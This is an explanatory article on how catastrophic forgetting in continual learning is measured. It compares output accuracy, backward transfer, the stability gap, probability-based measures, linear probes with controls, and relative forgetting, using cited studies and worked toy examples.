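# Measuring catastrophic forgetting in continual learning from internal representations

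## Why a network's final accuracy can misstate what it has forgotten

Continual learning trains one neural network on a series of tasks in sequence, instead of on all of them at once. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. When a network trains on a new task, its performance on earlier tasks usually falls, often to little better than guessing. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, writing that new training "may drastically disrupt performance on previously learned items". In 1990, Roger Ratcliff also found that well-learned information disappeared rapidly as new information was learned.

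Researchers still mostly measure forgetting by performance. They test the old task once training has finished and compare the result with the network's earlier accuracy. But a network can stop giving right answers for different reasons. If the old task was to tell cats from dogs, the information that separated them may be gone from the network's internal activity, and only more training on cats and dogs will bring it back. Or the information may still be there but the last layer no longer fits it, and a small repair is enough. Final accuracy can be the same in both cases.

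### Tasks, checkpoints and two ways of testing

A task sequence is the ordered list of tasks the network trains on. Split MNIST, a popular toy example, divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. While the network trains on one pair, it has no access to images of the others. Some methods relax this restriction through replay, which stores a small number of old examples and mixes them into later training.

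*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as two parts, although training usually adjusts them together. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers called the representation. The readout, or head, is the final layer, which turns the representation into scores for the possible answers. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights in both parts, saved at one moment of training. Experimenters commonly save one after each task, and the last one holds the final weights.

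What counts as a right answer depends on the test. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, give the example of a system that learns about cats and dogs and later about cows and horses. In task-incremental testing the system knows which task an image comes from, so it only has to tell a cat from a dog. Class-incremental testing withholds that hint, and the system must choose among all four animals. (Their remaining type, domain-incremental learning, keeps the same answers throughout and changes the kind of input, as when a car learns to drive in new weather.)

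The two tests can give different results for the same output. Suppose a cat picture gets a score of 0.30 for cat, 0.10 for dog, 0.50 for cow and 0.10 for horse. Class-incremental testing counts this as an error, but task-incremental testing ignores the cow and horse scores and counts it as correct.

Researchers disagree about whether a network should choose among all the classes seen so far or only among those in one task. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, favour choosing among all classes because networks aren't given task labels in practice. If a task had only one class, the label would give away the answer. Hess and colleagues test within one task's classes because choosing among all classes gets harder with every task, which confounds the measurement. On Split MNIST, guessing scores 50 percent within a task throughout training, but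 its score across all classes falls from 50 to 10 percent as tasks are added. A network could therefore forget nothing and still score lower across all classes. The within-task test is a cleaner measure of forgetting, though it gives little indication of how the network would perform without the task label.

### The accuracy matrix

The standard bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Each time the network finishes a task, the experimenter tests it on every task and writes the results down as one row of a table. The entry A(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. With T tasks the table has T rows and T columns, and the bottom row holds the final accuracies. The usual forgetting score for task j is

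forgetting of task j = A(j, j) − A(T, j),

the accuracy just after the network learned the task minus the accuracy at the end. Averaged over all tasks except the last, it equals what Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call backward transfer, with the sign reversed.

Backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after a network trains on later ones, can reveal forgetting that the final average accuracy hides. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise digits in twenty tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle, in a single pass over the data. Final average accuracy was nearly the same for plain sequential training (0.53), elastic weight consolidation (0.55), which penalises changes to weights important for old tasks, and a set of small separate networks, one per task (0.56). But backward transfer was −0.08 for the plain network, −0.19 for elastic weight consolidation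 and zero for the separate networks, which cannot interfere with one another. The network trained with elastic weight consolidation had learned the tasks much better than the plain network, but then forgot more of what it had learned.

Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a variant that measures forgetting from the highest earlier accuracy. In their example, a task's accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four rows. The usual score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, while theirs is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because the second task had helped the first before later ones hurt it. The variant accounts for that temporary gain, but in a long sequence it will somewhat exaggerate forgetting, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to lie above the true level.

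Either way, every entry in the table is an accuracy, the share of answers that came out right.

### One forgetting score, two kinds of damage

A small example shows what the table leaves out. Suppose a network represents each input as a point on a plane, with every input of class A at (1, 0) and every input of class B at (−1, 0). The readout takes the weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights (1, 0), and answers A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. The sum is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so accuracy is 100 percent.

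Later training changes the backbone in one of two ways. The first rotates the plane by 90 degrees, which puts class A at (0, 1) and class B at (0, −1). The old readout now computes 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for class A and also gets 0 for class B, so accuracy drops to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The second moves both classes to the single point (0, 0). The old readout again gets 0 for everything, and accuracy is again 50 percent. The forgetting score is 50 points in both cases.

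If we keep the backbone fixed and fit a new readout on labelled examples of the old task, accuracy after the rotation returns to 100 percent. The weights (0, 1) now give sums of 1 and −1. After the collapse, no readout, however complex, can tell the classes apart, because it receives the same point for both.

After a turn of 60 degrees, the sums are 0.5 and −0.5, so the old readout's accuracy stays at 100 percent although the margin has halved. After a turn of 180 degrees, the classes have swapped places and the old readout gets every answer wrong, even though they are as far apart as before.

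Real networks undergo mixtures of such changes in hundreds of dimensions, and researchers have begun to measure each kind separately. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) does this in a small synthetic network, tracking how individual features shrink and how they become misaligned with the readout. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023) names misalignment as the primary cause of the accuracy loss in its image-classification experiments.

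The readout can fail after an even more trivial change than a rotation. Davari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that permuting the features, so that the same numbers reach the readout in a different order, causes total forgetting by the usual measure. The representation is still as useful as before, because reordering the features loses no information. In the two-number example, swapping the coordinates moves the classes to (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the rotation also put them.

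In one experiment, they trained a network on ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, using ordinary training with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2 percent just after learning to 20.8 percent at the end, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. A linear probe, which is a new linear readout fitted to the final representation, reached 64.8 percent. Not all of that reflects memory, because a fresh readout would also beat guessing on a network that had never trained on the first task, using features learned from other photographs. But the 20.8 percent clearly understated what the backbone could still support.

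*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls the loss in the network's own answers shallow forgetting and the loss that persists after refitting the readout deep forgetting. These correspond to output forgetting and representation forgetting. The gap between them was pronounced when all tasks shared one readout and much smaller when each task had its own. This is consistent with part of the apparent loss coming from how the readout chooses between old and new classes.

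A network's answers on an old task and its activations both come from its final weights, so the activations are not a separate store of older knowledge. The experimenter loads the last checkpoint, runs old-task inputs through it, and can record either the outputs or the activations one layer below. Refitting the output layer on those activations also uses labelled data from the old task, which the network did not have during its later training.

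The distance a network's weights move does not show how much it has forgotten. Suppose the last layer of the toy backbone is a two-by-two weight matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves the points unchanged. The rotation replaces these rows with (0, −1) and (1, 0). All four entries change by 1, so the weights move a distance of √4 = 2. The collapse changes only the top-left entry, from 1 to 0, so the weights move a distance of 1. Although this change is smaller, it destroys the information needed for the old task, which a new readout could still recover after the rotation.

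In real networks, how far the weights move can be a poor guide to how much the outputs change. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) compared how far a network's weights moved with how far its outputs moved on the same images. For most of training, the two distances between successive passes over the data were negatively correlated, so the outputs tended to change less when the weights moved further. Three networks that started from different random weights all learned the training images perfectly but ended far apart in weight space.

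### Forgetting between the tests

The accuracy matrix has one row per task, so it records accuracy only at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every training step instead. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at the start of a new task, then recovered partly or fully as training went on. They named this temporary drop the stability gap.

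The measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on how often the network is tested. In one experiment by De Lange and colleagues, a network with a replay store learned a hundred classes of photographs in twenty tasks, with class-incremental testing. Its final average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9 percent. They also computed min-ACC, which averages the lowest accuracy each old task reached at any point after the network had learned it. With a test at every step, min-ACC was 0.5 percent, below the 1 percent expected from guessing. Testing every thousand steps gave 3.6 percent, because the less frequent tests missed the lowest accuracies.

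Limited replay cannot fully explain the drop. It also appeared with methods that restrict changes to the weights or train the network to imitate its former outputs, and it grew when successive tasks were less alike. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports the drop even when the network trains jointly on the complete data of every task so far. Replay is meant to approximate this joint training, so missing data cannot be the only cause. Something about the path that training takes must also contribute.

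Recent evidence extends the finding to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) used two simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each problem had three versions, which differed only in the rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection, applied to the system's readings, such as the four numbers that describe the cart and pole. The system kept practising all the versions it had met, in equal shares. Even so, with all four learning algorithms, performance on earlier versions fell sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely.

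For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first version stayed near the checkpoints' level all along the straight line between the weights of successive checkpoints, although it had dipped badly during the actual training between them. So good performance at two checkpoints, and everywhere on the line between them, does not show that the network performed well throughout the training that connected them.

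Refitting the readout does not remove this limitation, because a probe applied only to the final weights still describes the representation at a single moment. The timing of the final test can also overstate forgetting. If the last task in a sequence is short, the test may come while accuracy is temporarily low, and a loss that further training would have repaired is recorded as forgetting. Testing more often addresses this and need not take much computation. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted that more frequent tests can give the accuracy matrix more rows than there are tasks, and De Lange and colleagues limited the computation by testing on a subset of a thousand examples per task. Saving checkpoints in the first steps after a task switch would make it possible to measure the activations more often as well.

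### What the output probabilities add

Accuracy also discards most of the information in a classifier's outputs. A classifier normally ends with a softmax, a function that turns its scores into probabilities summing to 1, and accuracy depends only on whether the correct class gets the highest probability. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four classes learned in two tasks. For an image of class 0, model A outputs the probabilities 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and model B outputs 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both models are wrong, but model A narrowly misses, while model B ranks the correct class last.

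They propose six measures that separate such cases. Each is an average over the test images and runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better. In the table, p is the probability of the true class, C is the number of classes, and rank is the true class's position when the classes are sorted from most to least probable.

| Measure | Value for one image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion Margin | 1 + p − largest probability | 0.99 | 0.35 |
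| True-Label Rank | 1 − (rank − 1) / (C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log True-Label Rank | 1 − ln(rank) / ln(C) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal True-Label Rank | (C − rank) / ((C − 1) × rank) | 0.33 | 0 |
| True Label Confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalized KL | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C) / ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues tested the measures on a network that learned CIFAR-100 in five tasks, with a replay buffer of 2,000 images. In 31 observations, the accuracy on a class was exactly zero. The middle half of the Confusion Margin values in these observations still ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the highest was 0.85. True-Label Rank had a median of 0.65. The measures based on the probability of the true class did much worse. The middle half of the True Label Confidence values lay between 0.00 and 0.01, so this measure had fallen to nearly zero along with accuracy.

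The finer signal can help in choosing which old classes to replay. When the method chose them from the trend in Log True-Label Rank over the last three epochs (passes through the training data), final accuracy was 41.1 percent, against 34.8 percent when it used the trend in accuracy. Using the ordinary training loss also gave 41.1 percent, so the gain comes from using a signal that changes gradually rather than from these particular formulas.

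High values need careful interpretation, especially for the Confusion Margin. It equals 1 whenever the true class has the largest probability, however small that probability is. It also equals 1 when all classes have the same probability, as they would for a network that could not tell them apart.

The toy network has this problem. After both the rotation and the collapse, the old readout gives every input a sum of 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. All six measures take the same values in both cases. The two networks differ one layer further down, where the rotated network still has two separate points and the collapsed network has one.

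## Training a linear probe on an old task

In a real network, the relevant layer has hundreds of activations per input, so researchers distinguish a rotation from a collapse by fitting a classifier to them. They usually use a linear probe, which they train on the old task's examples while keeping the backbone fixed. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum. An ordinary readout has the same form, so a readout with the right weights could match any linear probe on the last layer.

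*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al.) turned linear probes, already a common way to judge representations, into a measure of forgetting. Later studies of continual learning have largely adopted this method.

### The procedure

1. Train the network on the task sequence and save a checkpoint after each task.
2. Load one checkpoint and freeze its backbone, so that fitting the probe cannot change the representation.
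3. Run the old task's training inputs through the backbone and store the activations with the correct labels.
4. Train a newly initialised linear classifier on the stored activations.
5. Run the old task's test inputs through the same backbone and record the probe's accuracy on them.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other checkpoints, with a new probe each time, and subtract the later score from the score just after the old task.

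The method takes little compute because each input has to pass through the frozen backbone only once. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes a current version that trains a new classification layer at every evaluation point, using stored activations and ordinary gradient descent.

In symbols, let f_a be the backbone after task a and f_b the backbone at some later point. X_a and Y_a are the inputs and labels of task a, L is the training loss, and T is accuracy on test data. The probe for each backbone is the weight matrix with the smallest loss:

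W_a = the W that minimises L(W f_a(X_a), Y_a)

W_b = the W that minimises L(W f_b(X_a), Y_a)

representation forgetting = T(W_a f_a(X_a), Y_a) − T(W_b f_b(X_a), Y_a)

Despite its subscript, W_b is a classifier for task a, fitted on task a's data. It is separate from the readout that the network learned for task b.

In one of their experiments, a network learned five classes of CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, and then learned the other five. The network's accuracy on the first five fell from about 85 to 63.6 percent. On those classes, a probe on the last block of layers scored 85.8 percent before the second task and 80.1 percent after it, so representation forgetting was 5.7 points, compared with roughly 21 points of output forgetting.

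Both scores in the subtraction should come from probes. In another experiment, the network learned CIFAR-100 online in ten tasks. Its accuracy on the first task was 18.6 percent just after learning it and 12.2 percent at the end, while a probe on the final representation reached 39.8 percent. Subtracting the probe's accuracy from the network's original accuracy would give a forgetting score of −21.2 points. But the readout had hardly had time to fit the representation when the original accuracy was measured, and the backbone then learned from nine more tasks, so 18.6 percent is much too low to serve as the "before" score.

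### What Davari and colleagues found

Their clearest example is a network trained first on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and then on CUB, a much smaller set of photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet afterwards for plain fine-tuning (ordinary training with no protection) and for two methods that try to limit forgetting. Learning without Forgetting penalises the network when its outputs for the old task change on the new images. The table shows elastic weight consolidation with a weak and a strong penalty.

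| Training on the birds | Own accuracy on ImageNet | Probe accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on the birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the birds | 71.59% | not given | not applicable |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.89% | 64.49% | 74.51% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 63.58% | 67.23% | 75.65% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, weak | 50.78% | 63.99% | 74.53% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, strong | 60.28% | 67.46% | 72.70% |

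On the old task, Learning without Forgetting beat plain fine-tuning by 12.7 points when measured by the network's own answers, but by only 2.7 points when measured with linear probes. Most of its advantage therefore came from keeping the readout matched to the representation. The result was similar when the second task was indoor scenes instead of birds, with a gap of 11.7 points in the network's answers and 1.6 with probes.

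Davari and colleagues conclude that Learning without Forgetting does no better than plain fine-tuning at keeping what the network learned from ImageNet. That goes a little far, because the 2.7-point gap between these two networks is probably real. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so random variation in the choice of test images accounts for only a few tenths of a point. Other training runs might still give a different gap.

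The "before" figure of 71.59 percent is the network's own accuracy, because they did not report a probe for that checkpoint. Probe accuracy should be close to this for a network that has just finished a long training run on the task. If so, plain fine-tuning lowered linear probe accuracy by about 7 points and output accuracy by about 21 points.

The ordinary ten-task CIFAR-100 experiment, in which plain fine-tuning ended at 20.8 percent, gave similar results. This table also shows the other methods' final accuracy on the first task.

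| Method | Own accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | no readout | 70.4% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

The methods keep their order, but the distance from worst to best falls from 40 points to 11.

Contrastive fine-tuning trains the backbone without a readout. Its loss pulls together representations of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes, using only images from the current task. It has no mechanism to prevent forgetting, but its probe score matched that of Learning without Forgetting. On a sequence of 200 tasks of five ImageNet classes each, its final probe score was higher than that of replay with five stored images per class. By the end of that sequence, plain fine-tuning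 with the usual loss had caught up with Learning without Forgetting.

In these experiments, the contrastive probe scores dropped at first and later stayed flat or rose. The network no longer received images from the first task, so a rise can't be memory of that task. The later photographs must have taught the backbone features that also help with it. The raw difference between two probe scores mixes this gain with the loss. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the difference by what the network gained on the task (relative forgetting) and compare with an exclusion network that never trained on it.

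The choice of measure can also change a conclusion about network design. When Davari and colleagues repeated the ten-task experiment with a network four times wider, the network's own final accuracy on the first task barely changed, from 20.8 to 21.2 percent, which suggests that width does not reduce forgetting. But the probe score rose from 64.8 to 70.5 percent.

### Which activations and which classes

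By default, the probe takes the last representation before the readout as input, because the network's own readout receives only that representation. A probe on an earlier layer tests whether the information is present at that depth, though later layers may discard it.

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) instead gave a linear model all the internal activations at once. They trained three kinds of image network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Afterwards, they fitted the linear model to the final network's activations for images of the first five classes.

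| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network, after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear model on all final activations | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear model on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The linear model recovered 83 percent of the lost accuracy for DenseNet, 93 percent for ResNet and 96 percent for VGG. The last row is a control with untrained networks. A network turns each small image into far more activations than the image has pixels, and the extra dimensions can make classes separable even when the weights are random. The untrained networks scored well above the 20 percent expected from guessing, but far below the recovered accuracy.

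The result does not show that the last layer's representation survived, because the model could draw on every layer and relied more on the earlier ones after forgetting. Comparing against an untrained network also does not separate memory of the first task from what the network learned on the second, because the untrained network had learned neither task.

The choice of classes matters as much as the choice of layer. Most studies fit the probe only to the classes of the old task, for the same reason that Hess and colleagues test outputs that way. Such a probe cannot detect confusion between tasks. If cats and dogs remain separable but cats have merged with the cows of a later task, a probe fitted to cats and dogs will still score perfectly, while one fitted to the classes of both tasks will not. Davari and colleagues list the class-incremental setting among the things their study leaves out.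 They fitted one probe to all hundred classes at every step, including classes the network had not yet been trained on, but that measures the general quality of the representation rather than how much of one task it has lost.

### What a linear change can and cannot hide

Linear probes ignore a large family of changes, and a short derivation shows which. It comes from Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*. Write z' for an input's old representation and z for its new one. Suppose that some matrix A turns every new representation back into the old one, so that z' = Az. Suppose too that the old representation separated two classes, meaning that for some weights w and threshold b,

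w · z' > b for every input of the first class, and w · z' < b for every input of the second.

Substituting Az for z' gives w · (Az), which equals (Aᵀw) · z. The weights Aᵀw therefore separate the two classes in the new representation, with the same threshold. A probe can learn these weights, so its score doesn't have to fall.

Rotations, reorderings and stretches all meet the condition, but the collapse does not, because no matrix can map (0, 0) to both (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

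Gu and colleagues used this as a training method. While the network learns a new task, they also train a matrix A and penalise the distance between Az and z'. This leaves the features free to change as long as a linear map can undo the change.

Ordinary networks meet the condition only in part. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested probes for a first task's classes on features taken after the network had trained on the next task, then applied a linear translation to those features. The translation restored most of the lost accuracy for plain training and elastic weight consolidation, which had the largest drops. It restored all of the lost accuracy only for Learning without Forgetting, so some of the damage under the other methods was more than a linear shift.

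### How well the probe fits

The formula uses the best linear classifier, but in practice an experimenter has only one trained with a particular number of images, number of passes and settings. Another linear classifier may do better on the same activations. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on what is linearly readable, apart from chance in the choice of test data.

A fitted probe's accuracy is a lower bound on the best possible probe's accuracy, so the difference between two fitted probes' accuracies can overstate or understate representation forgetting. Suppose the best possible probes would score 85 percent before training on new tasks and 80 percent after, so true representation forgetting is 5 points. If the fitted probes fall short by 1 and 6 points, they score 84 and 74, and the measured forgetting is 10 points. If the shortfalls are reversed, both probes score 79, and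 the measured forgetting is zero. The shortfalls cancel only if they are the same size at both checkpoints, which is more likely when both probes have trained until their accuracy stops improving.

Published settings vary. Davari and colleagues trained most of their probes for 20 passes through the data, but used 70 for the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment. Except for CIFAR-10, they usually cropped, flipped and recoloured the images at random, which means the activations can't be computed once and reused in every pass.

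Regularisation, which keeps the probe's weights small, matters more after forgetting than before it. In a network with 512 features, Gu and colleagues found that classifying ten classes took only about ten directions in activation space, while a network that had learned 100 classes together needed about 80. Under plain fine-tuning, the activations gradually stopped varying much along the directions that old tasks had used.

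Gu and colleagues describe those directions as forgotten, but a shrunken direction may still carry the information. If the toy network's classes sit at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0), a probe needs weights a hundred times larger than before to produce the same scores. A strong penalty on large weights, or a short training run, pushes the probe to rely on activations that vary more but carry less information about the class. Rescaling each activation to the same spread before fitting reduces the problem. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this using the mean and standard deviation of the fitting data.

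The same work fits a probe at the input and after every layer and reports the highest test accuracy. This is reasonable for a claim that information is gone, since a probe at any of these points could have found it. It is too generous for a claim that information has survived, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Choosing the layer and the settings on separate validation data avoids this.

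### How much labelled data the probe gets

A ten-class task from CIFAR-100 has 5,000 training images, 500 per class. A linear probe on a 512-dimensional representation has 513 × 10 = 5,130 weights, including one constant per class. With only a tenth of the images, the probe has 500 points in a 512-dimensional space and can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, so perfect training accuracy would be meaningless.

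Gu and colleagues trained probes on varying shares of the training data. They compared fine-tuning with their penalty to plain fine-tuning and to a strong replay method. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with the penalty reached about the same probe accuracy as the replay method, even though fine-tuning stored no images. On CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the penalty's advantage over plain fine-tuning was clearest when the probe had a large share of the data.

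A small labelled set can thus hide a real difference between two networks, because both probes are short of examples. It can also produce a difference between networks that hold the same information, because a probe needs few examples when the classes are compact and well separated, and many when the information lies in weak, entangled directions. Scores at several data sizes show both how much information remains and how easily a classifier can use it, while a single score at full size shows only how much remains.

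### Nearest neighbours and class means

Some classifiers need no training. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a test input the most common label among the stored examples with the closest representations. A class-mean classifier averages the representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. Neither requires choosing a learning rate or training length, but both need labelled examples of the old task.

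Class-mean classifiers place stricter requirements on the shape of the representation than a linear probe does. Suppose class A has points at (0, 1) and (10, 11), and class B has points at (1, 0) and (3, 2). A linear rule separates the classes, since the second coordinate exceeds the first only in class A. The class means are (5, 6) for A and (2, 1) for B. The point (0, 1) is closer to the mean of B, so the class-mean classifier gets one of the four points wrong.

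In their experiments, Hess and colleagues got similar results from nearest neighbours and linear probes. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on sequences of text-classification tasks. Probes showed almost no forgetting for most models and methods, but measures of how well the classes cluster, which use no trained classifier, showed a moderate loss. The researchers attribute the difference to the newly trained probe, which can compensate for a representation that has shifted or weakened. A near-zero drop in probe accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the representation has stayed the same.

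### Probe capacity and control labels

A good probe score can come from the representation or from what the probe itself learned, and the latter is more likely with a more powerful probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. A large enough network attached to the activations could learn the old task from scratch.

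Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on what the model has learned rather than on memorising labels. They trained probes to predict the parts of speech of English words from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They also made a control task by giving each distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

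| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the control labels show that the large one could have memorised nearly everything. Shrinking the hidden layer or using less training data made probes much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe during training and was the most popular remedy, did not reliably help. The linear probe was the most selective without any tuning, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes for measuring forgetting as well.

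Selectivity can also rank two representations in the opposite order from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but had lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Word identity was probably easier to read from the first layer, and the probe could use it. Two checkpoints of one network could differ in the same way, so a small change in probe accuracy between them may reflect how easily the probe can memorise from each.

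*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed label in the control, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control was misleading. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself, scored 74.48 percent on the control labels and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. When a representation encodes word identity, it contributes to the control score, so the score doesn't measure the probe alone.

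*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes evaluating a probe by the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, instead of by accuracy. A probe that must memorise the labels takes more bits than one that finds a simple rule. The paper reports that this measure does not need the tuning that selectivity requires.

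Image tasks need a different control because a photograph usually occurs only once, so experimenters shuffle the labels instead. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models trained on symbol sequences, is an example of current practice. It uses ten different shufflings and gives the control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. On held-out data, the control probes stayed at chance level, while most of the real ones reached or nearly reached 100 percent.

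The shuffled control matters most when someone reports accuracy on the training data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 two-layer probes on language-model activations. Of the 591 that fitted their training data almost perfectly, only 165 did well on held-out data. The other 426 had memorised the training data.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tests whether a more powerful probe is worth using by training probes of increasing width on true and on shuffled labels. If accuracy rises much faster with width on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, the representation probably holds information that a linear probe misses. However, in some of the tests in *Refit the Probe*, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one, scoring 0.525 against 0.560 in one layer.

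The main worry in continual learning, though, is that features from other tasks may be enough for the probe to learn the old one. A control with shuffled labels cannot detect this, because the probe would have found a rule that generalises and the control would still score at chance. The proper comparison is an exclusion network.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* studies models that learn sequences built from nested rules, some of which are deleted by later fine-tuning. Here the probe is trained only on examples of the remaining rules and tested on the deleted ones. It can score well only if the deleted rules still produce intact representations that encode the answer in the same way as the kept rules. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that the information survived than it would be for a probe trained on the forgotten material. A low score is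 ambiguous, since the information may remain in another form.

A low score from an ordinary probe is also weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a property. *Excess Separability* states the consensus that a failed probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

### A probe score is not the network's performance

Training the probe requires old-task labels, which the deployed network lacks. A network with 20.8 percent accuracy on the old task gets about four in five answers wrong, even if its probe score is 64.8 percent. The probe score estimates the accuracy that someone with the old data could reach by retraining only the readout.

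*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a caution from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not by itself show that meaningful task knowledge remains. It therefore adds two tests, one of which resets the classifier and measures how much performance recovers.

With only a little old data, the repair achieves much lower accuracy than the full probe. After contrastive fine-tuning on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the full probe reached 70.4 percent on the first task, while a class-mean classifier with five stored images per class reached 48.0 percent.

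Kim and colleagues saw a similar gap in language models. After plain sequential fine-tuning, average accuracy over all tasks was 11 percent. Retraining only the output layer on each task's data before testing raised it to 75 percent. They also tried a version that a deployed system could use, with roughly one stored example per class and a single refit per checkpoint. On a different model, that version raised accuracy by 24 points, averaged over four combinations of dataset and training method, compared with the 64-point gain from the full refit above.

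## Choosing the comparison that shows what was lost

A linear probe can score well on an old task even when the network has kept nothing from training on it. The probe may be using features learned on other tasks, and some of its accuracy may not depend on training the network. An experimenter has to know what the probe would have scored on a network without memory of the old task before counting its score as evidence of that memory.

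### What a probe scores on an untrained network

The comparison that takes the least compute is a network with the same layers and random weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) fitted probes at every stage of a small network for handwritten digits before training it. Passing the images through the random layers cut the probes' test error from 8 percent to 2 percent. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports a similar effect on ImageNet. A linear classifier reached 3.4 percent accuracy on the raw pixels and 10.3 percent on 4,096 features from untrained copies of ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. Guessing among the thousand classes gives 0.1 percent.

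*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) shows that random features can outperform the representations that networks learn from a single pass through a stream of data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found "responses" to emotional photographs in a dead salmon. In the paper's example, the language model BERT was given random weights, and a simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. This comparison matters most when an effect is far above chance but only slightly larger than the effect in the randomised network.

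The paper also lists partly trained checkpoints among the useful comparisons. Continual learning experiments usually save these anyway, and the one from just before the old task contains whatever the network had learned from earlier tasks.

### Relative forgetting

Hess and colleagues use that checkpoint to define relative forgetting, the share of the performance gained during a task that later training removes:

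relative forgetting = (score just after the task − score later) / (score just after the task − score just before it)

The same formula works for the network's own accuracy and for a probe's. Here are invented numbers for a task with five classes, where random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

| | Before the task | Just after it | At the end | Gain | Loss | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
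| Linear probe | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 86% |
| Network's own output | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 92% |

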